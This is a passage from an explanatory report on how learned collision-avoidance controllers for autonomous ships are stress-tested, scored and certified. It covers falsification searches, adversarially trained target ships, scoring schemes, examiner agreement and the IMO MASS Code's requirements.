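A search must compare how close different runs came to a breach. Robustness, the positive or negative margin that the wave-basin monitor used, allows this comparison, but a true-or-false verdict does not.

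For a simple statement such as "the ship has turned at least 20 degrees", the margin is the difference between the measured value and the threshold. The margins then combine as follows:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Eventually" takes the largest margin over the period, and "always" takes the smallest.
- "If A, then B" takes the larger of B's margin and A's margin with its sign reversed.

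Margins in metres, degrees and metres per second are hard to compare, and the largest numbers can hide the rest, so Müller and colleagues convert them all into seconds. For example, they divide a distance by the ship's top speed and an angle by its fastest turning rate, about 0.86 degrees per second.

Suppose a give-way ship has turned by 0, 12, 26 and 30 degrees at four successive checks. Its margins against the required 20 degrees are about −23, −9, 7 and 12 seconds. The ship only has to reach 20 degrees eventually, so this part of the rule scores the best margin, 12. If the best margin for "no collision is possible" is −4, the two parts together score −4, the lower of the two. The ship turned far enough but narrowly broke the rule because it did not get clear in time.

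If the crossing condition fails by 30 seconds in a run, the whole formula scores at least 30, however badly the ship steered. A search that used only this total would have trouble distinguishing a well-handled encounter from a run with no other ships.

Müller and colleagues give each run two scores. Input robustness measures how far the run was from triggering the rule, and is positive when the rule did not apply. Output robustness measures how well the ship followed the rule once it applied.

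### Searching for a ship that causes a breach

The search starts from a random position for each ship, then looks for a way to steer the other ship that makes the own ship fail. It can set the other ship's acceleration and turning acceleration at each of 80 steps, so it searches over 160 numbers. The simulator runs each candidate encounter with the current policy controlling the own ship.

If the rule did not apply, the search tries to lower the input robustness, which brings the ships closer to a real encounter. If the rule did apply, the search tries to lower the output robustness until it is negative. The search also adds a large constant to the score of every run in which the rule did not apply, so that any genuine encounter ranks ahead of those runs.

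The other ship must obey the rules too. When it is the stand-on vessel, it stops accelerating and steadies its course. In a head-on meeting, it turns about 20 degrees to starboard, holds the new course and then returns to the old one. Without this condition, the search could make the other ship swerve into the own ship's path, and the researchers would learn nothing about the policy from the failure. They also use only one other ship, because with more, the search could easily put the own ship where it has to break one rule to keep another.

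The search stops when it finds a breach or after 320 attempts. Each round of training adds 16 new encounters to a pool that holds up to 1,024 and drops the oldest. The policy trains on encounters drawn at random from this pool, and the next search looks for failures of the updated policy.

Müller and colleagues compared three search methods. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. Particle swarm optimisation moves each candidate in a group towards the best point it has found and the best point the group has found. Simulated annealing changes a single candidate at random and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as the search continues.

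The researchers trained the baseline policy for the same 20 million steps on random traffic, in which the other ship wandered gently. They used 90 runs to tune its settings so that it followed the rules in as many genuine encounters as possible, then reused those settings for the other policies. They trained each type of policy ten times. The table gives the averages on the 10,000 random encounters.

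| Measure | Random traffic | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Kept the rules when one applied | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

Falsification roughly halved the rate of breaches in encounters where a rule applied, and the choice of search method made little difference. But the policies trained this way also got into more such encounters, so breaches as a share of all runs fell only from 4.3% to about 3.6%. Müller and colleagues see the extra encounters as a good sign because the ships interact more often in the way the COLREGs describe, though a mariner might prefer a ship that avoided them.

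However, the share of runs that reached the goal fell by almost 30 percentage points, and the researchers do not report how the other runs ended. They observe that the policies made larger evasive turns, especially in crossings and overtaking. Some ships may have run out of time. A run lasts 20 minutes, and the goal is roughly 8 to 12 km away. The reward discourages speeds above 10 metres per second, and a ship at that speed covers 12 km in 20 minutes, so a wide detour leaves little chance of arriving.

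A harder test used 10,000 encounters from the pools that the searches had built up during training. The baseline followed the rules in 35.9% of the encounters where a rule applied, while the other policies did so in at least 71.7%. Some of this gap may be because the other policies had trained on encounters of the same kind. Each policy reached the goal in between 26% and 31% of runs.

The comparison also gave each policy the same number of training steps rather than the same amount of simulation. Each round's sixteen searches, of up to 320 attempts each, can add up to 5,120 simulated encounters that the baseline did not run. Müller and colleagues argue that this extra simulation becomes worthwhile when a designer needs very high compliance, because random traffic produces fewer and fewer failures to learn from as the policy improves.

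Even after this, when a rule applied in an ordinary encounter, the policies still broke it about one time in ten. Müller and colleagues recommend a safeguard at sea, such as the mask that Krasowski and Althoff built, to catch the remaining breaches. That mask works with a fixed list of actions, and nobody has yet extended it to the continuous controls that these policies use.

### Encounters from people and from records

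The best-known hand-made set, the Imazu problems, has 22 encounters, of which four involve one target ship, seven involve two and eleven involve three. Anyone can repeat them and see what each one tests. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) describes a simulated hydrofoil going through all 22 at 25 knots. In the fourth encounter, the target should give way but does not act in time, so the hydrofoil has to avoid it.

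A set of only 22 encounters cannot show what happens when a target is slightly faster or turns a minute late. It also becomes less useful the more people use it, because adjusting a controller until it passes all 22 in effect trains it on the test. The set specifies where the ships start but not the minimum safe distance between them, so each researcher has to choose one.

Encounters rebuilt from AIS records include things that nobody would think to put in a template. Meyer and colleagues discovered that their policy got lost in a narrow passage between islands only because they tested it on a real coastline. But in their example of a successful trip through those islands, the own ship met no other vessel in the narrow part, as they point out. Recorded traffic is also mostly uneventful, as Krasowski and Althoff found.

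Accident records are a richer source of dangerous encounters. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* describes how to reconstruct real collisions from the ships' tracks and create new encounters by exchanging the ships' roles and positions. These cases are realistic and dangerous, but they are based on encounters in which human crews failed. Crews can collide because they are tired or not looking, whereas a neural network might fail in traffic that any officer would find simple.

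*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026), which reviews these approaches, finds that no systematic method yet produces many varied dangerous encounters while preserving the character of real traffic. Testers can combine several sources. Japan's inspection method, for example, combines basic, practical, real-sea and accident scenarios, according to a seminar presentation by the Japanese project MEGURI2040 (2026).

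### Ships trained to collide

Reinforcement learning can also train the other ships to create difficult encounters. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used PPO with a memory of earlier observations to control two target ships at once. The own ship had a simple conventional collision-avoidance system whose known weakness was dealing with several threats one after another instead of together.

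Each target ship could add up to five waypoints to its route, changing direction by no more than 30 degrees at each. The learner earned the highest reward for a collision with the own ship, and otherwise lost more points the wider the miss. Other reward terms encouraged the targets to head for an interception and discouraged abrupt changes of direction, to keep their tracks plausible.

After 10 million training steps, the targets caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. A tester needs only the inputs and outputs of the system under test, so the method would suit an approval body that has to examine a manufacturer's secret software. One of the researchers works at DNV, a company that certifies ships.

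The targets hit the own ship in 68 of the 100 situations, but they had trained on those same situations, and real ships do not try to hit each other. The 68% is therefore not an estimate of how often the own ship would collide at sea. In some of the other 32 situations, the targets were too slow or too far away to hit it, so those runs are not evidence of safety.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the own ship's controller so that it turned to port instead of starboard. Against this version, the same targets caused only 19 collisions, but the figure rose to 55 after further training against a random mixture of the two controllers. The port-turning ship had seemed safer mostly because the targets had been trained against a ship that turned to starboard. A designer who fixes a fault and then repeats an old set of attacks could overestimate the controller's safety in the same way. However,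 training new targets for every version is slow, since a single run took more than five days on average with 64 processor cores.

The reward for the targets has no term for the COLREGs, so a target can abandon its duty to give way and steer at the own ship. The resulting collision might be entirely the target's fault. Müller and colleagues' search avoids this problem because its other ship always obeys the rules, but it therefore cannot test whether a controller copes with a ship that breaks them. Rule 17 requires ships to handle both cases, so a thorough tester would need both kinds of search and would have to judge their results differently.

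### Estimating the untested encounters

A search that finds no failures may still have missed one in an encounter it did not try. Torben and colleagues (2022) partly address this problem in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. They write the requirements in temporal logic and score each simulation by its robustness. They then fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model predicts the score of an untested encounter from the scores of similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

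Suppose only the target's speed varies, and tests at 6 and 8 metres per second gave robustness scores of 12 and 4. For a speed of 7, the model might predict a score of 8 ± 3, and for a speed of 11, a score of 1 ± 9. The lower ends of these ranges are 5 and −8, so the program would test 11 next. A negative score there would be a breach, while a positive one would reduce the uncertainty at nearby speeds, and the program would move on to the next speed where a breach still seemed possible. It can stop when the lower end of the range is above zero at every speed.

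In that case the tester can make a statement about the whole range of encounters at a chosen level of confidence, which neither of the other searches allows. That confidence assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. A learned policy may turn to starboard in one encounter and to port in an almost identical one, and if the change happens in a narrow band between two tests, the model will miss it. The method also suits a handful of variables, such as a target's speed and heading, because covering every combination of the 160 numbers in Müller and colleagues' search would take far too many simulations.

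### From the simulator to the sea

All these searches run in simulators, so they may find failures that depend on a flaw in the simulator and miss real ones that depend on something it leaves out. Müller and colleagues' ship model, for example, has no wind, waves or current.

Domain randomisation is a common remedy for an inexact simulator. Researchers vary the simulator during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it. In Sim2Sea, Cui and colleagues added small random errors to the policy's observations and commands. They also gave each training episode a current with a random direction and peak strength. During the episode, the main flow varied between 80% and 100% of that peak, with a small random disturbance added.

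The masked policy was trained in two simulated areas, each 2 km square. One had a coastline and fish farms, and the other had a port behind a breakwater. Three fixed and three moving obstacles were in the way. The policy reached its goal in 93% of test runs along the coast and 90% at the port. A policy with COLREGs terms in its reward and no mask reached its goal in 83% and 77%.

The researchers then tried the policy on a 17-ton vessel with two jet engines. The vessel can reach 32 knots but kept to 10 in the trials, while the policy chose a heading once a second. An operator stayed on board and could take over at any time.

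In both areas, the vessel followed a smooth course to its goal without a collision. A version trained without randomisation steered an oscillating course. A version without access to its earlier observations manoeuvred erratically and collided, even though it had the same action mask as the others. The mask assumes that a vessel moves off in a straight line on its new heading, which a heavy vessel doesn't do. Krasowski and Althoff's proof depends on a similar assumption.

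These trials are good evidence that a policy can learn to handle a real hull in a real current, but weaker evidence about how it handles traffic. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only in the vessel's computer, in the same layout as in training. The system took account of real ships that it detected by AIS, but Cui and colleagues do not report how many it met, how many trials they ran or what share succeeded. They also did not test whether the vessel followed the COLREGs.

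### Bad seamanship that passes the test

Falsification searches for breaches of the formulas, so it can't find bad seamanship that the formulas allow. Better simulators and longer searches wouldn't change this.

Under the crossing formula, for example, a ship could turn to starboard, get clear, swing straight back towards the target, and turn away again when a new encounter began. Each turn would satisfy the formula, so the search would find no breach, even though the target's crew would see a ship zigzagging towards them and have to guess its intentions. Few mariners would call this the positive and seamanlike action that Rule 8 requires.

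Müller and colleagues' formulas also cover only the duties of a give-way ship, so a policy that swerved every time it should have kept its course and speed would still satisfy them.

The opposite error, rejecting a lawful manoeuvre, does more harm in training than in testing. For example, a policy may slow down in good time and pass safely behind the target when the formula's author forgot to allow anything except a turn. The search counts this as a failure and adds the encounter to the pool. The policy then practises that encounter, with a penalty for each breach, until it stops slowing down. In an ordinary test, a mariner who looked at the track could overrule the verdict, but nobody looks at the tracks in falsification-driven training. A more thorough search therefore removes the lawful manoeuvre more completely.

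## Judging seamanship and approving a controller

A mariner who overrules a formula still has to grade the manoeuvre. Rule 8 requires a ship to act in ample time and make a noticeable turn, and a ship can do this well, passably or badly. Anyone who approves a controller therefore has to score how well it complies and decide what score is good enough.

### Marks for an encounter

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, devised a scoring scheme for a "road test" that autonomous vessels would take before sailing among crewed ones. They had found that researchers often claimed compliance with the COLREGs without saying which rules they meant or how fully their systems followed them. One planner they discuss ruled out port turns in head-on encounters but did not favor turns large enough for other vessels to notice.

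Their program uses recorded tracks to give each encounter two scores from 0 to 100%, one for safety and one for compliance with the rule that applied.

The safety score depends on four distances that the evaluator chooses: a collision, a near miss, the minimum acceptable distance and the preferred distance. In the basic version, the score is 0 at the collision distance, rises in straight lines between the others and reaches 100% at the preferred distance. The evaluator can also take account of angles, because crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing equally close behind it. One option multiplies the distance score by

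(1 − cos α) / (1 − cos 80°)

where α is the own ship's direction as seen from the other ship's bow at the closest point. The factor is 0 dead ahead of the other ship, 0.28 at 40 degrees off its bow, and 1 from 80 degrees onwards. A matching factor covers the other ship's direction from the own ship's bow.

The compliance score starts at 100% and falls with each fault.

| Conduct | Cost | Default settings |
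|---|---|---|
| Give-way ship acts late | Grows with the distance closed since detection | Maximum left to the evaluator |
| Give-way ship makes too small a change | Up to 50% each for course and speed | No cost for a 30-degree turn or for halving speed |
| Give-way ship crosses ahead | Left to the evaluator | None |
| Stand-on ship turns | Up to 50 points | Starts at 2 degrees, reaches the maximum at 30 |
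| Stand-on ship slows down | Up to 50 points, in proportion to the speed lost | Ignores changes under 0.2 metres per second |
| Ship meeting another head-on holds its course or turns to port | Failure | None |
| Overtaking ship starts treating the encounter as a crossing | Failure | None |

A stand-on ship loses no marks for slowing to pick up a pilot or turning to avoid a different vessel. But an evaluator who has only the tracks must guess why the ship manoeuvred. Woerner and colleagues do not fully model what a ship would have done in an empty sea, and leave that to later work. They also excuse a stand-on ship for taking avoiding action only when it is *in extremis*, meaning in imminent danger. Rule 17(a)(ii) permits action earlier than that, so a ship could lose half the marks for a lawful turn to starboard.

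The default settings contain a gap. The program ignores the penalty for a small turn whenever that penalty is below 30%. For a turn of x degrees the penalty is 50% × (30 − x) / 30, which drops below 30% once x exceeds 12. A give-way ship that keeps its speed and turns 13 degrees therefore loses nothing, while one that turns 11 degrees loses about two thirds of its score. Yet Woerner and colleagues themselves report that mariners customarily expect at least 30 degrees and that case law puts the minimum at 35. (In head-on encounters the program applies the penalty directly, so the gap does not arise.)

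### A late turn that goes far enough

If the own ship in the 354 m crossing holds its course until four minutes before the closest point and then turns 90 degrees to starboard, the ships end up on opposite courses with a DCPA of about 2,170 m. As in the earlier examples, this assumes the turn is instant.

If the preferred distance is one nautical mile, the safety score is 100%. Each ship will pass with the other directly off its port side, so the angles don't lower the score either. The turn is three times as large as it needs to be.

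The penalty for delay is

D × (distance at detection − distance at the turn) / distance at detection

where D is the largest deduction the evaluator allows. Suppose the own ship detected the target at 10,000 m. It turned at about 2,740 m, so it had used up 73% of the distance. With D at 50%, the same as for several other faults, it loses 36% and scores 64%. If the pass mark is 70%, it fails. A turn 12 minutes before the closest point, when Salter's master mariner would have acted, would have scored 91%.

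Failing this ship is reasonable because the target's crew saw the give-way vessel take no action for more than ten minutes, and they might have started a manoeuvre of their own. The encounter would have received a perfect score if it had been judged on distance alone.

But the verdict depends on numbers that the scheme doesn't specify. With D at 40%, the same turn scores 71% and passes. The score also depends on the detection distance. It would fall to 57% if the own ship had a better radar and detected the target at 20,000 m, and rise to 77% if a poor radar detected it at 5,000 m. The evaluator can prevent this by using one standard detection distance for every ship, but then has to choose that distance.

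Woerner and colleagues let the certifying authority set the pass mark. They also want designers to honour customs, such as small craft keeping clear of big merchant ships even when the small craft have priority. A small stand-on vessel that followed this custom would lose marks under the default penalties.

Automatic marking is attractive mainly because testing produces far more simulations than people could mark. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues that formal verification suits such complex systems poorly, which leaves testers relying on simulation. However, automatic schemes mark only what they can measure. The one in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* assumes that a vessel's speed is safe when the encounter begins. It also leaves out much of what people mean by seamanship: last-moment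 manoeuvres, lights, sound signals, restricted visibility and the discretion that Rule 2 gives seamen when they meet several vessels at once.

### What the Warsash instructors assessed

The alternative is to ask mariners. The MAXCMAS project, for which Salter codified good seamanship, installed a collision-avoidance program from Queen's University Belfast in one of the bridge simulators that Warsash Maritime Academy uses to train seafarers. According to Rolls-Royce, the project used the academy's networked simulators to study how crews reacted to realistic situations, improved the program accordingly, and then ran it at sea on an unmanned vessel.

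Eshan Rajabally of Rolls-Royce, who led the project, said it had demonstrated collision avoidance "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour". As evidence, he says in Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (2018) that Warsash instructors assessed the program exactly as they would assess a person.

That is a sensible way to decide whether a program deserves to pass, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could tell the program from a good seafarer. An instructor can pass both a cautious officer and a bold one and still tell them apart. To support the stronger claim, assessors would have to try to sort a mixture of unlabelled human and automatic tracks, and fail. Salter reported that human crews tended to turn earlier than the program, a difference the assessors might have used.

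The instructors were also not independent. Warsash mariners had supplied the answers that Salter used to define the program's intended conduct, so colleagues from the same academy were likely to approve of the result. A panel from another country, or from a shipping company with no part in the project, would have been harder to satisfy.

Simulator assessment also has practical limits. In *The Use of Marine Simulators for Assessment of Merchant Navy Deck Officer Competence*, Habberley investigated whether an earlier Warsash simulator, which showed only night scenes, could supplement the oral examination for officers. His first experiments indicated that it could not test a master's shiphandling in harbours. The simulator needed too many staff, its field of view was too narrow, and assessing one person conflicted with assessing the bridge team. Modern simulators have a better view, but staffing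 would be a severe problem if instructors had to watch thousands of runs.

### When examiners disagree

Published figures on how often mariners agree when they grade the same manoeuvre are hard to find. Salter's remark about six masters with seven views was not a measurement, and his procedure kept only the answer they settled on. The harbour study by Christensen and colleagues counted an option as acceptable if at least 60% of raters accepted it, so up to 40% could have objected to it.

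A proper measurement would have to allow for luck. Suppose two examiners each pass 80 of 100 runs and give the same verdict on 76. That sounds consistent, but if they had passed runs at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, compares the two:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

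A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these examiners agree rather poorly. A controller that matched one of them perfectly would not satisfy the other about a quarter of the time.

A larger panel makes the verdict more repeatable. If 70% of all qualified examiners would accept a manoeuvre, one examiner picked at random passes it 70% of the time, a majority of three passes it 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. But the majority verdict does not show that three in ten examiners still think the manoeuvre is wrong.

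Whether disagreement among examiners matters depends on what they disagree about. The treaty often allows several good answers. In the Ever Smart case, Teare accepted that a range of times could reasonably count as early, and Rule 13 lets a ship overtake on either side. Examiners who would each have acted differently may still agree that none of their choices deserves a fail. An approver should therefore define a set of acceptable manoeuvres instead of one correct answer, as examiners of human officers already have to, and ask "Would you fail an officer who did this?" instead of "What would you have done?"

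Mariners will still disagree to some extent when asked the better question, because they also differ about what the rules permit. This disagreement matters more for a controller than for a human officer. One officer's doubtful habit affects one ship at a time, and the next officer probably has a different habit, but a company that installs one policy on 100 ships repeats the policy's doubtful choice on all of them. An approver could reasonably require broader agreement before passing a controller than before passing a person.

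### What the MASS Code asks for

Approvers have had an international text to work from since July 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) describes goals instead of prescribing technology. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

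The Code adds little detail to the treaty on collision avoidance. A MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, and its navigation system should be able to act in accordance with the COLREGs. Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely" and based on an assessment of risk, and the action should not create another situation with intolerable risk to the ship or to others. That last requirement echoes Rule 8. The Code gives no distances, times or angles for these requirements, so designers still have to choose them.

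Its requirements for people are firmer. The master stays responsible even when working from a remote operations centre ashore, and should have the means to intervene. If anyone else is on board, the master must be too. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the automatic functions. The override should be simple, work immediately and not depend on the system it overrides.

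To obtain a certificate, a company submits its design to the ship's flag state, the country where the ship is registered, or to an organisation acting for it. The flag state can ask for a good deal:

- a description of what the ship will do, where, and under whose supervision
- a risk assessment and a test plan that covers failures and unexpected inputs
- full-scale tests, which simulation may supplement but should not replace
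- logs detailed enough to reconstruct automatic decisions, kept for at least 30 days
- a further survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect a system's stability.

The last of these probably applies to a retrained policy. Retraining can change a ship's behaviour in encounters unrelated to the fault the designer wanted to fix, so a flag state would have good reason to repeat the tests.

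The requirement that software should be "transparent and explainable" for all its decision-making processes may cause the most trouble for learned controllers. If it means that an operator must be able to find out why the ship turned, it will be hard to meet with a neural network alone. But the Code also describes explainability in terms of auditable methods, data sources and design documents, which a careful company could supply for a trained network. A COLREGs mask would help under either reading because it can record which rule removed which action.

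The Code's basic criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but it sets no pass mark. The company and the flag state agree on how to assess that level. Two flag states could therefore approve controllers that treat quite different distances as safe, even though ships using them would meet at sea.

IMO planned to restart its working group in December 2026 to prepare an "experience-building phase", in which governments will submit data on how the voluntary Code works in practice. This phase would be a good opportunity to collect the missing figures on disagreement. IMO will develop a mandatory version in 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and plans for it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

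### The 55 benchmark encounters

A flag state that wants a common test can use one from the certification company DNV. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, describe 55 situations in which the own ship meets one, two or three others. They chose these by studying past traffic, interviewing experienced navigators and analysing how the rules interact. The set covers head-on meetings, crossings and overtaking, with the own ship as both give-way and stand-on vessel, and the general duties in Rules 2 and 8. All the ships are power-driven and in sight of one another.

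DNV intends the set for "pre-screening". If a controller fails any of the 55, its maker has to change the software before the next round. A controller that passes is then tested on variations from a generator, which can produce any number of them by changing the ships' speeds, bearings and meeting times, because a small change can cause a failure. DNV also publishes an open format for describing scenarios and results, so that different laboratories can run the same tests.

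Passing all 55 encounters is a low standard. Even if they were a random sample of real encounters, 55 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. Every target in the standard set is also on an exact collision course with the own ship, so the set never tests whether a controller recognises a doubtful risk, such as the 354 m crossing, or leaves alone a ship that will pass safely.

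Pedersen and colleagues write that sea trials and the first months of service reveal the common failures, but that some situations may occur only once in 100 or 1,000 years of operation. With 100 ships running the same software, a situation that one ship meets once a century would occur about once a year across the fleet.

The Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) has tested a commercial product on the DNV set. In an earlier project, which began in 2017, MARIN wrote its own scenarios to examine collision avoidance, the COLREGs and good seamanship. Its *First ever autonomous vessel trials held in the North Sea* describes how it then connected a system from the company Robosys to a full bridge simulator. The trials at sea used a 26 m crew boat.

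In October 2026, MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reported that MARIN had run Robosys's current software through the 55 encounters. The tests also included dense traffic rebuilt from AIS data, fishing vessels, navigation near the shore, random encounters and cases written by experts. MARIN produced scores for safety, predictability and compliance, but the article does not give them. The headline also claims more than the text, which describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems "once mature".

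The article also does not explain whether VOYAGER AI uses a learned policy to choose its manoeuvres. The "AI" in its name could refer only to recognising ships in camera images, with hand-written rules making the steering decisions. None of these accounts from IMO, DNV, MARIN or MarineLink identifies an approved or commercial system that uses a learned policy to choose avoiding manoeuvres. One may still exist, since a manufacturer can sell such a system without advertising how it works. DNV's researchers allow for the possibility by listing faulty training data among the reasons a collision-avoidance system might fail.

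### Simple waters and a person on call

An approver who doubts a controller's judgment can limit where it operates and require it to call a person when conditions change. The MASS Code provides for both. Each ship has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits, and each automatic system has its own design limits within that envelope. A system should be able to detect whether it is inside its limits and alert the operator when it is about to leave them. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that was planned in advance and should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment.

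One advantage of this for learned controllers is that an approver can match the limits to the evidence. For example, Krasowski and Althoff's proof covers two power-driven ships on the open sea, so a certificate could allow their mask to operate only on the open sea and only with one other power-driven ship nearby.

The need for judgment is harder to check against a limit than wind speed, wave height or position. The Code's example of a traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with X left for the company to fill in. Such a limit would restrict a ship passing 20 anchored vessels, even though it can do so without difficulty. It would let the ship continue when converging with one other ship, even though the two can collide because each waits for the other, as in Salter's example.

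A controller could watch for more specific signs of trouble:

- every available manoeuvre breaks a duty to some vessel
- the measured angle is so close to a boundary that two rules might apply
- a give-way ship has not turned by the time most would have
- the camera shows something that the system has not met before
- several policies, trained from different random starts, choose different manoeuvres.

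Each of these checks detects a kind of doubt that the designer anticipated, so they all miss a controller that is confident and wrong. For example, if all the policies were trained in traffic without fishing boats, they may well agree on the same bad turn near a fishing boat.

Making the alarm more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Suppose one encounter in 100 needs a person's judgment, and the alarm catches 95% of those but also sounds in 5% of the rest. In 1,000 encounters it will sound about 59 times, and only nine or ten of those alarms will be necessary. An operator who has dismissed five false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one. One encounter in 2,000 will still need judgment without setting off the alarm.

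Christensen and colleagues estimate that the operator also needs up to several minutes to understand the scene. If the controller in the 354 m crossing sounds the alarm with 406 seconds left and the operator needs three minutes, the distance between the ships falls from about 4,600 m to 2,600 m before the operator can act. The ship then gives way late, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. A 30-degree turn to starboard at that point would give a DCPA of about 1,000 m, compared with 1,530 m when the alarm sounded.

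The Code requires that operators have "ample time" and enough information to take over, so a system that called them this late arguably would not comply. A system that calls earlier will also call more often, because many encounters that look difficult at ten miles resolve on their own. A large ship cannot simply stop during the handover, so the controller has to handle the difficult encounter alone for the first few minutes.

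One operator may look after several ships. The Code allows for control stations that show alerts from more than one ship, and suggests a flag state may need to review its approval when a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one. Ships on the same route are likely to run into fog or heavy traffic together, so their calls will tend to come at the same time.

These problems are manageable on a quiet route with few hazards and an operator who has little else to do, and an early service should probably start there. But a certificate for simple waters excludes the crowded, complicated encounters that were the reason for using a learned controller. In simple waters, a shipowner could use a hand-written planner, which would be easier to explain to the flag state.
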